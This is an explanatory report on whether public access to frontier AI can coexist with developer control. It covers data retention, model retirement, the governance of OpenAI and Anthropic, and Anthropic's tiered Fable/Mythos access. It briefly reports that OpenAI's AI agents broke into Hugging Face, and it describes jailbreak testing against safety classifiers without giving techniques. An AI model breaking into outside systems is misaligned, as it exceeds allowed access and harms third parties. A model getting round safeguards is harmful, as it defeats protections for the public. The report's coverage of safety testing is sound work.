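# Whether public access to frontier AI can coexist with independent control by developers

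## What public access and developer control mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas most earlier AI systems did a single job. A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, build the leading models and decide who may use them, on what terms and for how long. Whether the public can have secure use of frontier models while developers keep that power is a question of AI governance, the field that studies the rules and institutions around AI. The answer depends partly on what "access" and "control" mean, and people use both words loosely.

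### Weights, servers and safeguards

A model is a network of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model very large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model, because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it and alter it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, so developers have reason to guard them.

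Most leading developers keep the weights on computers that they own or rent, and people use the model remotely. Some use a website or an app. Businesses and programmers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but publication cannot be reversed.

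Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Training the model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, while filters and monitoring run separately from the model. Filters screen requests and answers, and monitoring software looks for signs of misuse in a customer's activity over time. Developers combine several safeguards because users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. A developer can keep filters and monitoring running on a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot make anyone else run them.

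### What a developer can see, block and change

Hosting a model lets the developer see what people do with it. OpenAI's *Your data* states that the company logs API use by default to look for abuse. The logs may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes keeping data for at least 30 days the default for the company's most capable models, and automated systems review what is kept. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company keeps this data because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a check that discards each exchange after reviewing it would miss the pattern.

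Some business customers can have their content left out of these logs, an option both companies call zero data retention. OpenAI must approve the customer first, and it can make particular models ineligible. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for approved customers, because the law requires it to report them.

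Blocking users is even simpler. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes that a provider can check the identity of API users, limit how many requests they send and cut them off at any time. Providers can also set age limits or refuse service to whole countries. Customers cannot avoid these controls by buying from a reseller. Anthropic applies its policies for the most capable Claude models wherever customers access them, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and it offers some of those models only to approved partners.

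Developers can also change or withdraw a model. Solaiman and colleagues warn that the model behind an interface can change without notice, and that filters can give users a false impression of what the model itself can do. Withdrawal usually comes with more warning. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. On June 11, 2026, it gave notice that it would shut down GPT-5 on December 11. That version of GPT-5 is dated August 7, 2025, so even a business that built on it immediately will have had about sixteen months to use it. Customers who fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on their own examples, will lose their versions on the same day.

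These powers can protect users as well as put them at risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access, lists a developer's controls after release as "monitor, throttle, revoke, patch, retire", and reserves the full set for the most capable systems. Its principle is that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability and potential for harm increase. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix or withdraw the model the next day, but the same controls leave customers' access insecure.

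### Four things called democratising AI

Companies often describe wider access as "democratising" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four aims that people use the word for, and show that they can conflict (*Democratising AI*, 2023).

The most common form of AI democratisation is the democratisation of use, which means making it easy for many people to use AI through low prices, simple interfaces and, in some regions, better internet connections. Seger and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable. For example, few people apart from pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from directly using an AI tool for discovering drugs, and somebody could use it to discover new toxins. The public could still benefit if only a small group had access to the tool, because the medicines could reach everyone who needs them.

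Democratising AI development means letting more people help design and build AI. Developers can share models, lend computing power or organise joint projects such as BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers built to work in 46 languages. Access to shared models is hard to limit. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them a week later.

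Democratising profits means sharing the money that AI companies make. Governments might tax the companies and redistribute the proceeds, or a company might adopt a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceed a substantial share of world economic output, such as 1 per cent. A person could receive such a payment without ever being able to use a model.

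Finally, the democratisation of governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared. Legislation is one way to do this, and another is a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group chosen by lot hears from experts and then deliberates. Seger and colleagues give this sense of democratisation priority over the other three. If the people affected by a technology would prefer to restrict it, as they do with some medicines, then restricting it is the democratic decision, even though fewer people will be able to use it.

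That is a convincing account of what the word ought to mean, but it is less helpful in deciding who should hold power in practice. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that existing political institutions are slow and cannot govern beyond their borders, and that open consultations attract self-selected participants. They also suggest that companies can voluntarily delegate decisions to citizens' assemblies. But a company that delegates one decision may keep the next, and the public would then take part in governance only when the company chose to let it.

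OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses "democratisation" in two of these senses. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises under that heading to give everyone access to AI and to ensure that key decisions are "not just made by AI labs". Altman describes no procedure for keeping the second promise. Altman also acknowledges that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for resilience, which is the sort of decision that a democratic process might be expected to make.

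### Available is not the same as usable

A model can be released to everyone and still be unusable for some people. Solaiman and colleagues separate availability, whether a developer has released a model or some part of it, from accessibility, whether people can use it. They divide accessibility into resourcing (the cost of hardware and of each use), technical usability (interfaces, skills and eligibility) and utility (whether the model does something useful for the person, for example in their language).

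Their clearest example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta lets people download. At early 2025 prices, running even a compressed form of it took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. The uncompressed form needed chips worth about $300,000. A customer of OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model of similar standing, needed no special hardware and paid $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $30 per million output tokens. For somebody with a few hundred dollars and no engineering skills, the closed model was much more accessible. These prices are out of date, but permission to download a model still doesn't give people the means to run it.

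Ease of use also helps people with bad intentions. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk for a general audience, Solaiman (2025) recalled that the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on January 1, 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on the plan. Solaiman gave the example to show that anyone can use a simple text box.

People tend to confuse how easy a model is to use with how secure their access to it is. ChatGPT is easy to use, but OpenAI can cut off access. A downloaded copy of Llama is hard to run, but its owner can keep using the same version for as long as the hardware lasts. As a middle option, other firms run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access to them. Such a host can turn a customer away, but the customer may find another host, and the original developer cannot shut the model off.

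*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three dimensions: which part of the model is offered, what a person may do with it, and which group the person belongs to. For example, the general public may be able to chat with a model, while safety researchers can study its inner workings. Kembery and colleagues warn that careless access could spread unsafe models around the world with no way to retract them, and that needless restriction could concentrate power and delay safety research. They also found that, as of 2024, experts had little data on which kinds of access lead to which results, so confident claims for or against wider access deserve some suspicion.

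### Independence from whom

Three relationships matter most to a developer's independence, and a company may have a good deal of freedom in one and little in another.

Developers are never completely independent of the state. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, places transparency, copyright and safety duties on developers of general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. A developer can obey such laws and still decide when to release a model. It would lose much more independence if it needed an official's permission for each release, or if an official could order it to stop serving a customer.

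Investors also have influence over developers, because they supply hundreds of millions of dollars and usually expect a return. Kembery and colleagues worry that companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly where doing so conflicts with their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations that directors owe to a company and its shareholders. Even a developer free of government interference might release a model early, or drop an unprofitable group of users, because its owners want it to.

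Large customers can also push back on a developer's terms, with far more bargaining power than an individual subscriber has. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the policy difficult to accept. Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them and talked with every US bank of global systemic importance. In September it announced a scheme that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and have their own staff review whatever the automated systems flag. This was a real concession, but it gave customers custody of the data without giving them a right to the model. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time filters and enforcement still apply.

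Whether independence is good for the public depends on whom the developer is independent from. A company free from investors may be able to keep serving people who bring in little money. Independence from the state protects users from being cut off for political reasons, but it may also leave them with nobody to appeal to when the company cuts them off.

### The argument that the two cannot coexist

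Behind many disputes about access lies an argument that none of the writers above states in this form. The version here is a reconstruction. It uses "public" and "independent" in strong senses:

1. Access to a model is public only if the developer cannot refuse or end it at will.
2. Control of a model is independent only if the developer can refuse or end access without another party's consent.
3. At any given time, the developer either has this power or does not.
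4. Therefore no model can be under independent control and open to public access at the same time.

A service can refuse people and still be public, provided that it gives a reason and someone else can review the decision. A public library may bar a reader who tears pages out of its books, but it cannot bar a reader for no reason, and the reader can usually complain to somebody above the librarian. This is why the first premise specifies refusal "at will". A developer whose refusals can be reviewed in this way does not have fully independent control, because it no longer makes the final decision.

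A similar objection applies to the second premise. Judges are independent although they must follow the law, so in everyday speech a developer can be independent without having complete discretion. But independence then comes in degrees, and so does the conflict. Each limit on the reasons for which a developer may refuse people makes their access more secure and the developer's control less independent.

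A more practical reply is that developers want customers and seldom have any reason to refuse them. A company that cut people off on a whim would lose business to its rivals, which probably explains why most users never notice that developers have this power. This is less reassuring for anyone who is unprofitable or politically awkward, and even less so in a sudden safety alarm, when several developers might restrict the same capability together. A hospital that wants to build its records system around a model needs to know whether the model will be available in three years, and the developer's reasonable behavior so far only partly answers that question.

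### Four ways out

The argument depends on four assumptions: "public" is meant in a strong sense, the developer makes the final decisions, one party holds all the relevant powers, and public access and developer control apply to the same model. Each of these assumptions can be false.

Society can accept access at the developer's discretion, which is roughly how people use most hosted frontier models today. The advantages are that the developer can act fast and a refused customer can turn to a competitor. The drawback is that people have wide use of the models but no right to it. Those who think the most serious risks come from misuse will accept this drawback more easily than those who fear the concentration of power.

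Published rules and outside review can limit a developer's control. Kembery and colleagues recommend that frontier companies publish access policies with clear criteria for extending access, rolling it back and not releasing a model at all. OpenAI's notice periods are a modest example. But OpenAI wrote them, can rewrite them, and made an exception for safety and compliance without naming an outside body to judge when it applies. Enforcement is the main difficulty, because review takes time and there may be no time for it if a model is dangerous, though a rule could let the developer suspend access first and justify the decision afterwards.

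The decisions can also be divided among several parties. Seger and colleagues mention proposals for review boards, drawn from several kinds of organisation, that would consider the release of high-risk models. Anthropic's scheme for its business customers is a narrower division, in which the customer holds the records and Anthropic operates the detection. Open-weight release is a more drastic one, since the developer decides whether to release the model and whoever has a copy decides everything after that. Dividing authority has a weak point when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still physically switch it off, whatever the parties have agreed.

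The remaining possibility is for a government, a university or a commons (a shared resource that its community governs) to supply a public model alongside the private ones. Private developers would keep their independence, and people they refused would have an alternative. The public supplier would need a great deal of money to stay near the frontier, and a model far behind it would be a poor substitute for work that needs the best. The public supplier could also cut off access, so users would be secure only if it, too, had to give reasons and answer to someone.

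### Five questions for comparing arrangements

Real arrangements mix these approaches, and the labels that companies and governments attach to them are not much of a guide. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who decides whether to release the model?
2. Who may use it?
3. On what terms, and at what price?
4. Who can withdraw it?
5. Who outside the developer can check what it does?

The answers can conflict, even for a single model. Meta decided on its own to release Llama 3.1, yet it cannot recall the copies that people downloaded. A hosted model may be cheap and open to almost anyone while one company has full control over its future. The last question is especially difficult because a developer can hire its own inspectors. Oversight is independent when the developer does not appoint, pay or instruct the people who check it. Those people also need enough access to the model to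 find problems, and the developer normally decides how much they get.

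## The documents that bind OpenAI and Anthropic to a public mission

Some of the checks on OpenAI and Anthropic are built into the companies' own legal structures. Both are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, whereas directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to shareholders. This balancing leaves directors a lot of discretion, so the strength of the public commitment depends on who can appoint, remove or sue them.

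### OpenAI's Charter and its nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. It wrote in its early filings that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", according to Fortune's (2026) comparison of successive versions of the mission statement.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets out a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity.

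None of this is a promise of access, since people can benefit from a system they never use, as Seger and colleagues pointed out with their example of a drug-discovery tool. OpenAI also warned in the Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much research it published. The Charter's most specific commitment is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project with similar values that comes close to building AGI first. If OpenAI did this, the public might have one fewer supplier.

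In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money, with the nonprofit's board in control. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and that the board gave way. Altman returned, and the directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats. The nonprofit could not enforce its most important decision, even though it had full legal control of the company.

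### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and pressed for changes. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version, in which the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

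When the deal closed, the foundation held about 26 per cent of the new company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and also the power to remove them. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that can vote on directors. These rights last only as long as the foundation holds the special shares, and its board may decide to give them up.

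On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings, but is not a director of the company.

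The committee has used this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and caused other delays by asking for more information. Kolter reported no pushback. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" and that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. The delays count against that view, though OpenAI has not explained when or why they happened.

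Other details support Weissman. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to name another. Two directors who joined that summer sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The campaign Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier security failures before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security".

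### What the attorneys general can enforce

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Two officials elected only by voters in their own states therefore act for everyone in the world whom OpenAI's decisions might affect.

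Under the California memorandum, OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the state attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed change at the foundation's expense. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it leaves time to go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the memorandum.

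The attorney general and OpenAI are the only parties to the memorandum, and they can end it by written agreement. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter, but does not include the Charter in the list of changes that need the foundation's approval.

One clause does create a right to use OpenAI's models: the company must give the foundation free access to models, APIs and staff when the foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. The foundation's board settles any dispute over what is reasonable. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, under the October 2025 terms, also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI can evidently make binding promises about access when the other side has the bargaining power to ask for them. The public has no such clause, though it may benefit from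 the public wealth fund OpenAI has proposed or from grants the foundation makes out of its stake in the company, which was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a private plaintiff. He co-founded OpenAI, helped fund it in its early years and now runs a rival AI developer. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI and Altman had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a profit-making business and that Microsoft had helped them.

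On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The time limit was three years. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that its for-profit arm dated from 2019. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the verdict. Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026).

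The verdict settled only the question of timing, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The case is also a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do, because Musk could at least point to donations, whereas someone who pays for ChatGPT has bought a service. Musk is also a competitor, which makes him an awkward representative of the public interest. In a letter to California's attorney general a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had accused him and other critics of spreading a false narrative for commercial gain. The accusation may be self-serving, but a court would have to consider that possible motive whenever a rival claimed to speak for humanity.

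### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic has no nonprofit above it. Anthropic acknowledges that becoming a public benefit corporation does not by itself make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders. To fill the gap, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trust influences Anthropic in four steps:

1. The trustees choose their own successors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that there are five positions, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Existing trustees fill them by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.
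2. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but elects four of the company's seven directors. One of the four seats also needs an additional approval.
3. Shareholders elect the other three directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of this vote through a single Class F share, so the founders can fill these seats without anyone else's support.
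4. The board supervises the executives, who decide how to train, price and release Claude.

Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four made a career in AI research, which partly supports that judgement, although the trust may still pick directors who know the subject.

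Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and announced the close of the sale, at $83 a share, on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before such a sale, calls its governance structure "novel" and refers investors to risk factors about it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes, hold mostly non-voting shares.

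### What can override the trust

The trust's position is less secure than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described several ways to amend the arrangement, including one that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent.

Outsiders have had trouble finding the exact rules. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post published shortly before the share sale, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. loops inferred that it must be in the unpublished agreement that governs the trust. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can elect. loops did find one useful protection, which requires Anthropic to tell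 the trust before taking certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trustees can then press their directors to intervene.

The share sale changed the balance again. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of shares that carries votes only on certain matters. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved at least partly from investors to insiders. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust could therefore become much more powerful once most of the founders have left.

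### Whose instructions Claude follows

Anthropic keeps control over Claude after giving somebody access to it. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave, which it uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators" (the businesses and programmers who build products on Claude), then "users" (the people who talk to it). Claude should give an operator's instructions roughly the weight of a reasonable employer's, and treat a user like an adult member of the public whom it has no particular reason to distrust.

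An airline that builds a booking assistant on Claude can tell it to discuss only flights, and Claude should comply even if a passenger asks for tax help. The airline can also loosen some of Claude's default restrictions within limits that Anthropic sets, and passengers cannot overrule either company.

The ranking is not absolute. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. Operators may restrict how Claude helps users but may not turn Claude against them. Claude may also refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, but it should not undermine Anthropic's ability to correct it or shut it down.

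These protections are worth having, and they apply even to people who have never heard of Anthropic's usage policies. But they govern how Claude treats people who already have access and give nobody a right to keep it. Anthropic wrote the constitution and can revise it, and a user whom Claude treats badly cannot ask a tribunal to enforce it.

### If a board ended public access to its best model

Suppose the board of either company decided to withdraw its best model from the public and use it only internally, an option that staff at both have debated.

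At OpenAI, both sides could quote the Charter. Opponents of the withdrawal would argue that a company with sole use of the most capable model "unduly concentrates" power. The board could answer that it was preventing uses that harm humanity, or that the model was not yet AGI, so the commitment did not apply. The safety committee would be little help to the opponents, because it can halt releases but neither state's published terms give it the power to order one. The foundation could replace the company's directors, but most of the foundation's directors would have to vote against a decision they had just made as directors of the company.

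The conditions that protect the mission might even make it easier to withdraw a model. Revenue is normally a strong reason to keep a popular model available, but once OpenAI's directors treat the matter as one of safety, they must disregard shareholders' interests. That rule exists to stop the company from selling something dangerous, but it also removes one of the public's more dependable protections against losing access.

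An attorney general could still go to court, and would be the most serious opponent OpenAI's board faced. The case would be hard to win if the board had a plausible safety reason, because "benefits all of humanity" is consistent with both releasing a model and withholding it. The case would be stronger if the board had ignored its own safety committee or had clearly withheld the model to enrich the company's owners.

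Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and it does not mention distribution. If Anthropic withdrew a model, the trust could replace the directors it had elected, but it could not itself restore the model. The founders could replace the remaining directors. No attorney general has a role comparable to the one at OpenAI, because Anthropic was never a charity. A model that follows Anthropic's constitution would not resist its own withdrawal.

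An ordinary member of the public would have no standing (the legal right to sue) to enforce either company's mission. A customer might sue over a broken contract, but only for a refund or a notice period. Under Delaware corporation law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the company can sue over how directors balance their duties. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent.

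At OpenAI, which is not listed, a 2 per cent stake would cost at least $4 billion, since the foundation's stake alone is worth nearly $200 billion. Anthropic is now listed, and at its closing price of $88.91 on November 20 the threshold was about 22,500 shares, worth $2 million. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so a thousand people with $2,000 each could bring a case, but subscribers who own no shares could not. The shareholders would probably lose, because the law accepts how directors balance competing interests if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it.

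### Whether a board needs an outside enforcer

Defenders of these arrangements can argue that the alternatives are worse. A company that answers only to the market will serve whoever pays the most, and a minister with power over access may use it against critics or foreigners. A board with a duty to humanity can refuse to do either. Anthropic describes its trust as a safeguard for "key junctures" when its decisions will affect people far beyond the company, and the trustees own no shares that could influence their judgment. Such a board also understands the technology and can act within days, while a court case might take years. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained are modest evidence that a mission-bound body can slow a commercial release.

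There is less evidence that it can win a serious fight. Gioino describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who found only three companies that had ever let guardians of a mission override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced that they would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Unilever, which owned the company, overrode them a year later by giving the distributor permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, since the directors who tried to make the company safer ended up outside the company. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but two of them went badly for the guardians.

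Fried preferred Anthropic's design, as it stood before the share sale, because a large majority of investors could dissolve the trust. Fried argued that the threat of removal would stop trustees from going too far. That may make sense for investors, but it is less reassuring for the public, because trustees who fear removal may give in when their duty to humanity conflicts most sharply with the company's interests.

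Critics reply that if no outsider can enforce a promise, keeping it is left to the board's discretion, however sincere the board is. Directors change, and Fried advises judging such structures by imagining "successors who are not as congenial" as the current members. The objection applies more to Anthropic than to OpenAI, which two attorneys general monitor. But they are elected officials, so the OpenAI model still relies on politicians, and a defender of independent boards cannot consistently treat politicians as both the danger and the safeguard.

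An outside enforcer also needs a specific obligation to enforce. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither OpenAI entity's mission explicitly mentions it. Access poses the same problem because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's mission mentions it. A court could enforce a rule that the company must give six months' notice, or may withdraw a model only on listed grounds, much more easily than a promise to benefit humanity.

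## How Anthropic offers one model at two levels of access

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. Anyone with a paid account can use Claude Fable. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has approved can use it. This is tiered access, in which a developer offers users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are. Anthropic therefore needs detailed rules on access. They specify which documents an applicant must show, how many colleagues may share an approval and how soon the company aims to decide.

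### From about 40 organisations to general release

The first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critically important software. The programme was meant to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers obtained a similar model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access to about 40 partners because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, and could use the model only for defence, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). In May Anthropic began telling partners that they could share their findings, tools and code with outsiders.

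In June Anthropic released the successor in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, and promised wider access to Mythos 5 later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Anthropic said it had since built better ones. The model itself had not become less dangerous. In one of Anthropic's recent tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

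The company has since updated the pair twice, in September and November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, confirms that the two still share one underlying model. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos, whereas in April the only users were the Glasswing partners.

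### How the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that stop the main model from responding when they detect signs of misuse. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user received a notice of the switch. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal.

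Fable 5.2 has a similar arrangement. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Businesses that use the API have to set up this rerouting themselves.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That rate is low for the public as a whole, but the affected sessions are unlikely to be spread evenly. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5 to reroute most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have been rerouted to Opus constantly, while somebody drafting contracts might never have been. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent but continued to bar work such as virology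 and toxicology.

Anthropic drew the line so broadly because the same skill can be useful or dangerous. It tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. Scientists use these viruses to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This ability is promising for medicine, but it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

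The classifiers did well in testing before the launch. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner also tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, and Anthropic conceded that it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak later in June prompted US export controls that took both models offline, and that the models returned by July 1 with a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

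Since some attacks will get through, Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers for 30 days so that it can monitor use after the fact. Attackers sometimes steal a business customer's login details, and Anthropic argues that such theft is hard to detect without watching for unusual activity. The company logs each time its staff look at the stored data and has promised not to train models on it. Some customers may still worry about who else could ask to see it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts.

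### Who can use Mythos for security work

People who defend computer systems often need to do what an attacker does. For example, they may have to write code that exploits a flaw to find out whether it is serious. Fable's classifiers block much of this work, so Anthropic runs the *Cyber Verification Program* to loosen them. The program has had three levels since October 2026, all of which now include Mythos 5.2.

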